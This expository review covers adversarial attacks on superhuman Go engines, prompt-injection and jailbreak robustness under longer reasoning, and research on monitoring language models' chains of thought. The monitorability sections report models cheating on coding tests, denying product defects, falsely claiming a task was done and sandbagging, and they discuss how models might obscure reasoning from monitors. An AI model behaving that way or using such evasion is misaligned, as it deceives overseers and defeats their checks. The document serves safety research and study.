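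Unlike Jenner and colleagues' chess puzzles, language tasks rarely have one correct answer against which to check a probe. A couplet, for example, can have many acceptable endings. Ma and Rui checked rhymes against a pronouncing dictionary that misses some valid ones, and Hanna and Ameisen used another language model, along with their own judgement, to decide whether steered stories made sense. Hanna and Ameisen's clearest result came from "a" and "an", because grammar determines which is correct. Researchers looking for a hidden aim in a deployed agent would have no known correct answer to check their findings against.

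Language models may represent several alternatives at once when they plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the same time, and when researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model prepared for "habit" instead. This resembles the chess positions in which Leela held information about two lines of play. But the experiments didn't show the model composing two versions of a line of verse internally and choosing the better one. In Sokoban, by contrast, researchers could watch competing routes suppress each other until one remained.

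Planning mechanisms also vary more between language models than between Sokoban networks. Taufeeque and colleagues replicated their main Sokoban results in four separately trained networks, whereas only one of Ma and Rui's 14 language models relied on the line break. Even within one model, Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and couplets. They think models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common tasks where planning most improves their predictions. An auditor who knows how one model plans a rhyme can't assume that another model does it the same way, or that either uses the same mechanism to plan software.

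Most of the detailed causal evidence comes from models far weaker than today's best, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen chose simple tasks because the Qwen-3 models struggle with complex planning. The planning experiment on the stronger Opus 4.6 used only one couplet. Planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 family, so current models may well plan further ahead. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, but this doesn't show how many steps it plans or whether it compares alternatives.

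## Attacks on superhuman Go programs

A rating of playing strength is an average over the opponents a program happened to meet. Safety often depends instead on the worst case, which is how the program does against someone who has studied it and is looking for positions it gets wrong. In Go, the average and the worst case differ greatly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that wins 97% of its games against a superhuman engine but loses to amateurs. A win rate that high means the engine has a fault that others can exploit repeatedly, whereas AlphaGo's one loss to Lee Sedol in 2016 could have been an accident.

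### Training an opponent to beat one program

The engine was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker with similar methods, but had it play a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. The attacker trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

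AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as AlphaZero would. The attacker's search instead runs KataGo's network wherever it is KataGo's turn, so it can look for moves that KataGo will answer badly. Anyone with a copy of KataGo can do this without inspecting its weights.

The attacker began with random weights and would have learned little from losing every game, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo. They switched to a stronger version each time the attacker won often enough, and later gave KataGo more and more search.

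The first attacker exploited a loophole in the scoring. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer rules it was using. The attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network without search. After Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

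Repeating the training against a patched version of KataGo produced a second attacker that used a different method, called the cyclic attack. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. It still played Go badly. After more than 2,300 games on a public server, its rank was about 17 kyu, which is novice level.

### A ring of stones

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. Connected stones form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker starts by giving up a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of connected stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker surrounds the ring from the outside. The attacker then fills the last empty points next to the ring and takes the whole ring off the board, which usually decides the game.

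KataGo could easily save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside it. Wang and colleagues think that someone who had played for a few months might find a saving move. But KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the problem only one move before the capture.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that such programs struggle to judge a group that loops around and connects to itself. These groups are rare in normal games, so self-play provides few examples.

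Wang and colleagues tested the idea by changing one or two stones to break the ring while keeping the state of the game almost the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. In layer 26 of the network, a few sets of activations changed across the entire board when the ring was broken. Later training against the attack changed the same activations. The error is most visible in this layer, though it may begin in an earlier one.

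The attack kept working when KataGo searched for longer. In these games the attacker used only 600 visits per move:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

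Other engines have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those win rates are low, but the attacker's search still simulated KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's, and even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the attacker's game records and played it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked program on the KGS Go server, and won again after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move. The attack is therefore a general plan that a person can understand, not a sequence of moves that works only against one set of weights.

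### Why ten million visits were not enough

A program with unlimited search would never make this mistake, because it would follow every line to the end of the game. KataGo's search is limited, so it relies on its value network to evaluate the position where each line stops. Almost all of those positions still contain the ring, since the stones stay on the board while the players move elsewhere. The network therefore makes the same error in almost all of them.

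Averaging doesn't cancel the errors, because they all favour KataGo, like MuZero's one-sided errors in Pong. Every move also seems to win, so the values don't steer the search towards the saving move. The visits then largely follow the priors, which were learned from searches with the same kind of value network.

The search can correct the mistake only by following a line to the capture, or close to it. There the stones come off the board and the network correctly evaluates the position as losing for KataGo. With enough visits, this evaluation changes the estimates at the root and KataGo chooses a different move.

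The more moves away a capture is, the harder it is for the search to find. Suppose the search sends a fifth of its visits down the right move at each step. If the capture is six moves away, one simulation in 15,625 reaches it, so a search of 4,096 visits will probably miss it. If it is eight moves away, one simulation in 390,625 reaches it. Ten million visits would then find it about 26 times, which hardly changes an average over the whole tree. A real search redirects its visits as it learns, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show how two extra moves can mean the defender needs 25 times as much search.

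Wang and colleagues' analysis fits this account. Their Go expert picked ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each that it could still have won. When they reran the search from these positions, KataGo chose a winning move in two of the ten with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. More search therefore did help, at budgets practical for important decisions.

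But the attacker had also learned to set deeper traps. The games in that test came from an earlier version, which had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits per move, while the final version had trained against up to 131,072. In 25 games that the earlier version won, the ring was captured an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. The average was 8.4 in 25 games that the final version won against KataGo with ten million visits. The researchers also took five positions from games won against KataGo with a million visits and let KataGo search them with a billion. It chose a losing move in all five.

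The falling win rates in the table also overstate how well search defends KataGo. The attacker's search assumes that KataGo plays its network's first choice without searching, which becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. The attacker lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, five of them after making a mistake in a winning position. When Wang and colleagues had the attacker simulate KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five, though one required simulating 100,000 visits for each of KataGo's replies.

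Testers can overrate a defence if they stop training the attacker too early. After 220 million training steps, search would have seemed to fix the problem, because the attacker consistently beat KataGo without search but won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The attacker still struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps, but by 545 million it was winning 95.7% of games against the patched program with 4,096 visits.

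### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. Within months, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new version that used just 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

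Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after another year of training, along with two others. They trained fresh attackers against each:

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
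| Added positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
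| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 version of KataGo had trained on positions from the attacks that beat its predecessor, yet a new attacker with a larger, more oblong ring beat it more than half the time, even at 65,536 visits. In a new kind of attack, called the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

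For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained the defender against the latest attacker and the attacker against the improved defender. After nine rounds, the defender beat the attackers from all earlier rounds but not the final one. The separately trained attacker, which had never played the earlier defenders, used less than 5% as much computation as the defender.

Search worked better when combined with this training. The separately trained attacker won 81% of its games against the hardened network at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The original KataGo, also at 4,096 visits, had lost 97% of its games to the original attacker. But the training made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original network won 66% of its games against the hardened one.

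The third defence tested whether the weakness comes from KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, whose layers can relate distant points directly. The program won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that it reaches top human level with 32,768 visits. The original attacker, which had never trained against this program, still won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. A retrained attacker won 78% of games when it used 65,536 visits.

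Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against itself may never need to build or attack rings.

Combining convolutional and transformer layers may help somewhat. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated the two in one network. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the attack succeeded 23.91% of the time against this network, compared with 70.44% against a purely convolutional one. However, this test used old attacks, and every defence that Tseng and colleagues tried also did well against those.

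None of the defended programs met a fairly modest standard that Tseng and colleagues call human robustness. A program fails if an ordinary player could take over from it at some point in a game and consistently get a much better result. Amateurs can do this against the ring attack by capturing the small group inside the ring. The defended programs didn't learn this rule from thousands of examples, though people can pick it up from a short explanation.

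The researchers think a fully robust Go program may be possible. Learning to resist a known attack takes little computation. In the nine-round experiment, the attack stages used 18 times as much as the defence stages. Faster ways of finding attacks would let a defender train on many more of them. Training against a varied population of opponents might also reveal the ring attack without anyone pointing it out.

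### Finding errors without an answer key

Wang and colleagues could measure success by counting wins, because the rules of Go determine who has won. An overseer checking a single evaluation from a superhuman system usually has no known correct answer to compare it with. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) instead ask the system related questions whose answers must be consistent. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

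Consistency tests of Leela Chess Zero used 400 search nodes per position. They checked whether its evaluation stayed about the same after a forced move, since playing the only legal move can't change who should win. They also checked this after Leela's own recommended move, and after rotating or reflecting boards without pawns or castling, where orientation makes no difference.

Leela passed most of the time. Its evaluations, on a scale from −1 to 1, differed by more than 0.05 between orientations of the same board in 20.2% of 200,000 positions, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09% (about 180). Some of the rare failures were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, it estimated Black's chance at zero because White could force mate.

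Searching eight times as many nodes reduced the number of these failures only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. A program that repeatedly altered positions to make Leela's answers disagree more found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did. Random testing can therefore make a system look much more reliable than it would be against an opponent who searches for its mistakes. Fluri and colleagues also found inconsistencies in Stockfish, so the problem isn't limited to engines that use Monte Carlo tree search.

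A system can also be consistently wrong. If KataGo misjudges a ring in every orientation, rotating the board won't reveal the error. Comparing its evaluations before and after its own moves would eventually reveal it, when its 99% estimate of winning suddenly collapses, but by then it is usually too late to save the ring. Fluri and colleagues stress that passing their checks doesn't show that a system is right.

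The method is easy to apply to language models because it needs only questions with related answers. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it wouldn't. In 10.9% of cases, the two answers added up to a total more than 20 percentage points away from 100%. A prompt that made the model consider both questions together cut this to 2.9%, but answers to reworded versions of the same question became slightly less consistent. GPT-4 is far behind today's models, so the rates are out of date. The side effect is still a reason for caution, because training a model to pass one check may not improve its reliability on others.

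### Does longer reasoning protect language models?

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of giving KataGo more visits is letting the model write a longer chain of thought. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, using two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied how much the models reasoned, without training them specifically against the attacks.

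In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked block of text, in which an attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any given length, their success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where the attacker had planted instructions in a web page.

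Forty people also tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was doing. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest. The three settings in between took 15.6 to 16.8 attempts, so attacks didn't get steadily harder as reasoning increased.

These results are more encouraging than the Go results, but the attackers were much weaker. The automated attacker that Zaremba and colleagues used stopped after 25 attempts, whereas Wang and colleagues trained theirs for the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor. The Go attacker also looked harmless against search for most of its training. Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist and that their models are breakable.

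They also found cases where extra reasoning didn't help. An attacker can exploit grey areas in the rules by rewording a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly breaks them, and the success rates of such attacks stayed high at every level of reasoning. An attacker can also try to make the model think less, which worked well against o1-mini. Attacks also succeeded more often when a model reasoned for unusually long at a given setting, apparently because it was stuck in unproductive loops. An operator can watch for unusually short or long reasoning, but can't assume that a long chain of thought was careful.

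*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 12 open models. The researchers set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens and prompted a model to continue if it stopped early. With more reasoning, one model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%. It also kept a secret in its instructions more often, with its success rate rising from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed in any of the models.

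Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to prompts that told the model exactly what to ignore or protect. This suggests a comparison with Go, where a search that reaches the capture can use reliable information from the board to correct the network's mistake. A model reasoning about an explicit instruction can similarly check its reasoning against that instruction. If the instruction is unclear, longer reasoning may not settle the question.

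The same study found a cost when attackers can read the reasoning. A model may mention a secret while working out that it mustn't reveal it. If every token has at least a probability p of giving something away, the chance of a leak somewhere in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is one in 10,000, the probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Wu and colleagues counted it as a failure when planted instructions appeared in a model's reasoning. By that measure, one 14-billion-parameter model's success rate at resisting the instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning got longer. The harm depends on what the attacker wants. Hiding the reasoning from users removes part of the risk and still lets an overseer read it, but a model that uses tools while it reasons can take a harmful action before it reaches its final answer.

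*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps a model resist an attack more when the parts of the attack resemble the model's training data, and reports larger gains in models that were more robust to begin with. The nine-round Go defender fits this pattern, since extra search protected it from the separately trained attacker much better than it had protected the original KataGo from the original attacker.

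Longer reasoning can also help a model detect harm that isn't obvious. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) studies requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines information scattered through a long text. More reasoning made GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, safer on these requests, but each increase helped less than the one before. The model has to combine the information before it can detect the danger, much as KataGo has to search before it can detect the capture.

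For more direct requests, the decision to refuse or answer may come before the reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained probes on four open models with up to about 20 billion parameters. The probes used the hidden state at the first reasoning token to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Given one request that the model refused and one that it answered, the probes ranked the two correctly 84–95% of the time.

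A probe can't show that the reasoning has no effect on the decision, so Ri and colleagues also cut chains of thought short after 20% of their length and sampled several final answers from each. The answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Many chains of thought contained sentences that seemed to switch between refusing and complying, but about 74% of these switches came when the outcome was already at least 95% certain. Forcing the models to continue past their usual stopping point also made no difference.

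Compared with no reasoning, reasoning left the usual outcome unchanged for 70–97% of requests. Three of the models complied more often with both harmless and harmful requests when they reasoned, and the fourth refused both more often. Overall, reasoning traded one kind of error for the other, either reducing refusals of harmless requests but increasing compliance with harmful ones, or the reverse.

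This resembles a tree search that starts from a bad evaluation and doesn't go deep enough to correct it. Deciding early can be fine, since many requests are easy to judge, but these models also made mistakes that their reasoning seldom fixed.

Reasoning also failed to help models detect attacks on other systems. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compares GPT, Claude and Gemini models with reasoning on and off, and every model did better with it off. The test allowed only small amounts of reasoning, with a limit of 1,024 tokens for Claude and Gemini and the low setting for GPT, so it doesn't show whether a much larger budget would have helped.

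## Experiments on whether written reasoning shows the plan

A search log from AlphaZero records the computation that chose the move, whereas a chain of thought may contain all, some or none of the computation behind a model's answer. In experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues, one model solved most of its mazes without writing a single valid search.

Reasoning text can also give an overseer information that a search tree never contains, because models sometimes state their aims and reasons explicitly. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give the example of a model that was misled by instructions planted in a website and wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor, usually another language model that reads the reasoning and the actions, could stop the transfer based on that sentence.

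A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. Monitorability is a looser standard, because the monitor only has to predict some property of the behaviour, such as whether the model is cheating. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. The missing step means the text isn't completely faithful, but a monitor that can also calculate 2 × 2 can still follow it.

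### Hints that models leave out

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the faithfulness of models' written reasoning by giving them multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had picked a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Both models are old now, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

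If a model's written reasoning doesn't mention the hint, that is good evidence that it left out something that affected the answer. But the test can't show how much a model leaves out when it plans something difficult, because copying a hinted answer takes hardly any reasoning.

Guan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Monitoring Monitorability* that chance also complicates the scoring. Suppose that without a hint, a model guesses among four options and so picks the hinted one 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks that option 85% of the time. The hint caused 80 of every 85 such answers, or 94%. But a researcher sees only the rise from 25% to 85%, which proves that the hint caused at least 60 of the 85, or 71%. Nobody can tell which individual answers those were. Guan and colleagues therefore give a monitor full marks for detection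 if it flags at least the provable share.

### Writing from need and writing from habit

In a position paper signed by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might reason in readable text. The task may require it, because a transformer's limited depth forces long chains of dependent steps through the written tokens. Or the model may tend to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to.

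Chess has a similar division. Without search, the Chessformer network finds almost every mate in one but misses many mates in five. A language model with the same abilities could find a mate in one without writing out its reasoning, so an overseer would learn nothing from the absence of written reasoning. The model would more often need to work out a mate in five in writing.

The hint experiments test whether models habitually mention the hints they use, because a model can use a hint without writing that it did. Low rates of mention therefore don't show that monitoring fails on tasks that require written reasoning. A monitor's success at catching models that happen to disclose what they did also doesn't show that it would catch one that didn't.

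Even when a task requires written reasoning, Korbak and colleagues do not promise that a monitor will find the harmful part. The text may contain only the harmless part, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. They also warn that more advanced models might learn to suppress or obscure their reasoning when they know it is being monitored. Their argument supports monitoring as one safety layer among several, and it gets weaker as models learn to do more reasoning inside a forward pass.

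### Twenty-four environments with known answers

A hint test covers one kind of influence on one kind of question. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a much broader suite, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Each environment gives the researchers a way to know what the model did without trusting its reasoning. They used three designs:

| Design | Example | What a good result shows |
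|---|---|---|
| Intervention | The user adds an opinion to a question about who was in the wrong in a dispute, and the model's verdict changes | The monitor can tell that a known influence changed the answer |
| Process | A physics problem about the speed of a muon (a short-lived particle), for which experts know three routes to the answer | The monitor can find a valid route in the reasoning |
| Outcome property | A programming task that is impossible to do honestly, so passing the tests proves that the model cheated | The monitor can detect a particular behaviour |

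Process evaluations come closest to testing whether the text shows the plan. The answers are hard to guess, so a model that gets one right has almost certainly used one of the methods experts identified. However, the experts may have missed a method, and the design has no clear negative cases, because a model that gets the answer wrong may have used a valid method but made an arithmetic error.

Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying the share of true cases it flags by the share of other cases it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. They chose this measure because it doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, so it allows a meaningful comparison between a well-behaved model and a badly behaved one.

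Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that read only the actions and final answers. Most of the frontier models tested, including GPT-5 Thinking and o3, were fairly monitorable by this measure.

Monitors did very badly on the disputes, where a user's opinion had swayed the verdict. They also missed cases in which every tool had failed but the model claimed to have finished the job. Guan and colleagues point out that this kind of lie is simple enough to need no written reasoning, which is what Korbak and colleagues' distinction would predict.

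OpenAI tested how model size affects monitoring by training models whose pre-training computation varied by a factor of about 100, giving them all the same reinforcement learning, and comparing them at equal levels of ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its reasoning can happen in its activations.

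Choosing the smaller model requires extra computation and slightly lowers ability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Jones's experiments with Hex showed that developers can save money by moving planning out of a search and into the weights. The monitorability tax is roughly what a developer gives up to move some planning back out of the weights and into text. The exact size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

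Guan and colleagues also measured monitorability during two large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It rose early in both runs and then mostly held steady, though it dipped noticeably midway through the GPT-5.1 Codex Max run. It largely rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. Two runs are too few to establish a general rule, and penalties for long reasoning could lower monitorability.

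One of the declines Guan and colleagues reported turned out to be a statistical artefact. In a test of whether models underperform on purpose, monitors seemed to get worse late in o3's training. By then the model had nearly stopped underperforming, and many of the remaining cases were ordinary mistakes that looked deliberate by chance. Each question had only 30 samples with the intervention and 30 without, so random variation could easily look like an effect. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the samples to decide whether a question shows a real effect and the rest to calculate the score. Under this rule, too few questions qualified after about step 600 to report a result.

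Overseers can also get more text to examine by asking follow-up questions after a model has answered. OpenAI asked models, for example, whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way. This generally helped monitors, especially when the first round of reasoning had been short. Most of the benefit depended on reading the reasoning that the models wrote before replying to the follow-up questions, because the replies alone revealed less.

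The suite measures how well monitors detect behaviours that its designers thought to include, in settings that models may recognise as tests. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have inflated the scores of OpenAI's own systems.

### How well models control their reasoning text

A monitor can rely more on a model's reasoning if the model can't easily shape it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested how well models can do this by giving them instructions about how to reason. A model might have to solve a science problem while thinking only in lowercase letters, or without using certain words that the problem calls for. The test suite, CoT-Control, pairs such instructions with existing benchmark problems to make more than 13,000 tasks.

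Across 13 models, between 0.1% and 15.4% of reasoning texts obeyed the instruction. The models were much better at controlling their final answers. They evidently understood the instruction, because they often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it and then continued to do so.

Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, and models that reasoned for longer had less. In one 7-billion-parameter model, control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. The Decoder reports that telling models about a monitor raised their control by up to four percentage points. OpenAI used a program to search for prompts that increase control, but the gains mostly disappeared when the type of instruction changed.

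Overseers worry that a model could leave its motives out of its written reasoning, and following an instruction about capital letters is only a proxy for that ability. A model that struggles to avoid a word might still be good at leaving out a motive. OpenAI acknowledges that the tasks may overestimate or underestimate control, and that it doesn't know why control is so low. The result was reassuring about the models of early 2026, but it gave no reason to expect later models to have as little control.

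By November, OpenAI had evidence that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning text (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). The March experiment found the opposite for reinforcement learning, but it tested only one small model trained on mathematics. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards, so a developer would have to measure it again for each new model.

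### What models can do without writing

The November study also measured how well models reason without a chain of thought. This ability determines which tasks a model can do only by writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that it improves with some changes to a model's architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model (the model after pre-training and before any later training).

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

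perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t)

T is the number of tokens in the text, and p_t is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position t. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity over the two is 4, which means that on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Developers have spent years trying to lower perplexity because better prediction usually makes a model more capable in general.

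Pre-training plausibly also helps a model reason silently, because human writing leaves out many steps. To predict the answer to an exercise whose author didn't show the working, a model has to do the working itself in the forward passes available, and pre-training rewards it for succeeding.

In December, draganover (2026) gathered further evidence for the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. The post compares perplexity with the time horizon, here the length of task a model can complete without a chain of thought. Researchers measure a task's length by how long it takes a person, and usually set the horizon at the length where the model succeeds half the time.

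According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, an internal OpenAI model has an estimated horizon of 25 minutes (range 15 to 50), and the trend would reach an hour in 2027. The analysis also includes a check on 25 open models. Switching reasoning off completely is hard from outside a company, so the analysis left out any Claude model that reasoned on more than 10% of questions. For the remaining Claude models, it counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong.

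A horizon of 25 minutes suggests that a model could often work out a plan that would take a person that long and write none of it down. But this doesn't translate directly into a number of planning steps, because people may spend most of those 25 minutes looking up facts the model already knows, or doing things in sequence that a network can do in parallel. A model could still need text for a long chain of dependent decisions, even if a person would get through it quickly.

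The comparison between models is also a correlation. Models with lower perplexity tend to be larger and trained on more data, and any of these differences might explain the improvement in silent reasoning. The cause may not matter much to an overseer, because developers usually change all of these factors together.

Architecture seems to affect silent ability separately from perplexity. Barlark reports that GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly uses recurrent depth, scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend for earlier models on one benchmark. The model looks normal in OpenAI's own analysis because OpenAI included it when fitting the trend. The post argues that if architecture can raise silent ability by itself, an agreement to stop lowering perplexity wouldn't be enough to stop that ability from growing.

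OpenAI describes both of its November measures as imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and a model that can control its text may never use that control to mislead anyone. OpenAI still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitoring relies on have weakened. A growing share of the reasoning that overseers can still read may be text the model did not need to write to solve the problem.

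### Training models to write informative reasoning

Developers might be able to strengthen that habit. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the answer, so the reasoning only has to be useful to the model. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) add a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the output that follows it.

They measure this with mutual information, which is how much reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The model writes several pairs of reasoning z and output o for the same prompt x. The reward for a pair is

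r = (1/|o|) [log π(o | x, z) − log((1/n) Σ π(o | x, z_k))]

where π is the probability that the model gives the output, |o| is the output's length in tokens, and the sum runs over all n pieces of reasoning for that prompt. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reward would be 0, because reading the reasoning wouldn't help anyone predict the answer.

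A model could raise this reward by inventing a private code in which innocent words stand for particular outputs. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by penalising changes in the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning. They also cap the reward for reasoning that is already informative, so that training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one.

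The researchers first tried to repair three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less informative. The first was GPT-OSS-120B, which had been trained for 200 steps to reason briefly. They scored its reasoning with measures from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). These use a language model to rate legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). On hard science questions, the earlier training had lowered the combined score from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss.

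The other two were a coding model that cheated on tests and a customer-service model that denied product defects. Neither gave a monitor much to go on at first:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding answers that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor detected | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| False alarms on other coding answers | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Product defects that the model denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
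| Denials that the monitor detected | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Longer text doesn't explain the coding result. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded length alone, the reasoning was about the same length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating. Without the penalty on changed outputs, detection rose to 54.5%, but false alarms also rose, to 20.1%.

Much of the improvement came from changes in the models' behaviour, and only part came from the models being more open about the same behaviour. In the coding experiment, the original model already tended to write correct code when it had reasoning like the retrained model's. So training mostly changed the reasoning the model wrote, and that reasoning led to honest code. This causal test shows that the written reasoning influenced the code in this model. Even after retraining, the monitor missed more than three in five of the remaining cheats.

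The method also helped a 7-billion-parameter model whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor read part of the reasoning and predicted whether the final answer would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose by 5 to 11 percentage points, and the reasoning got slightly shorter.

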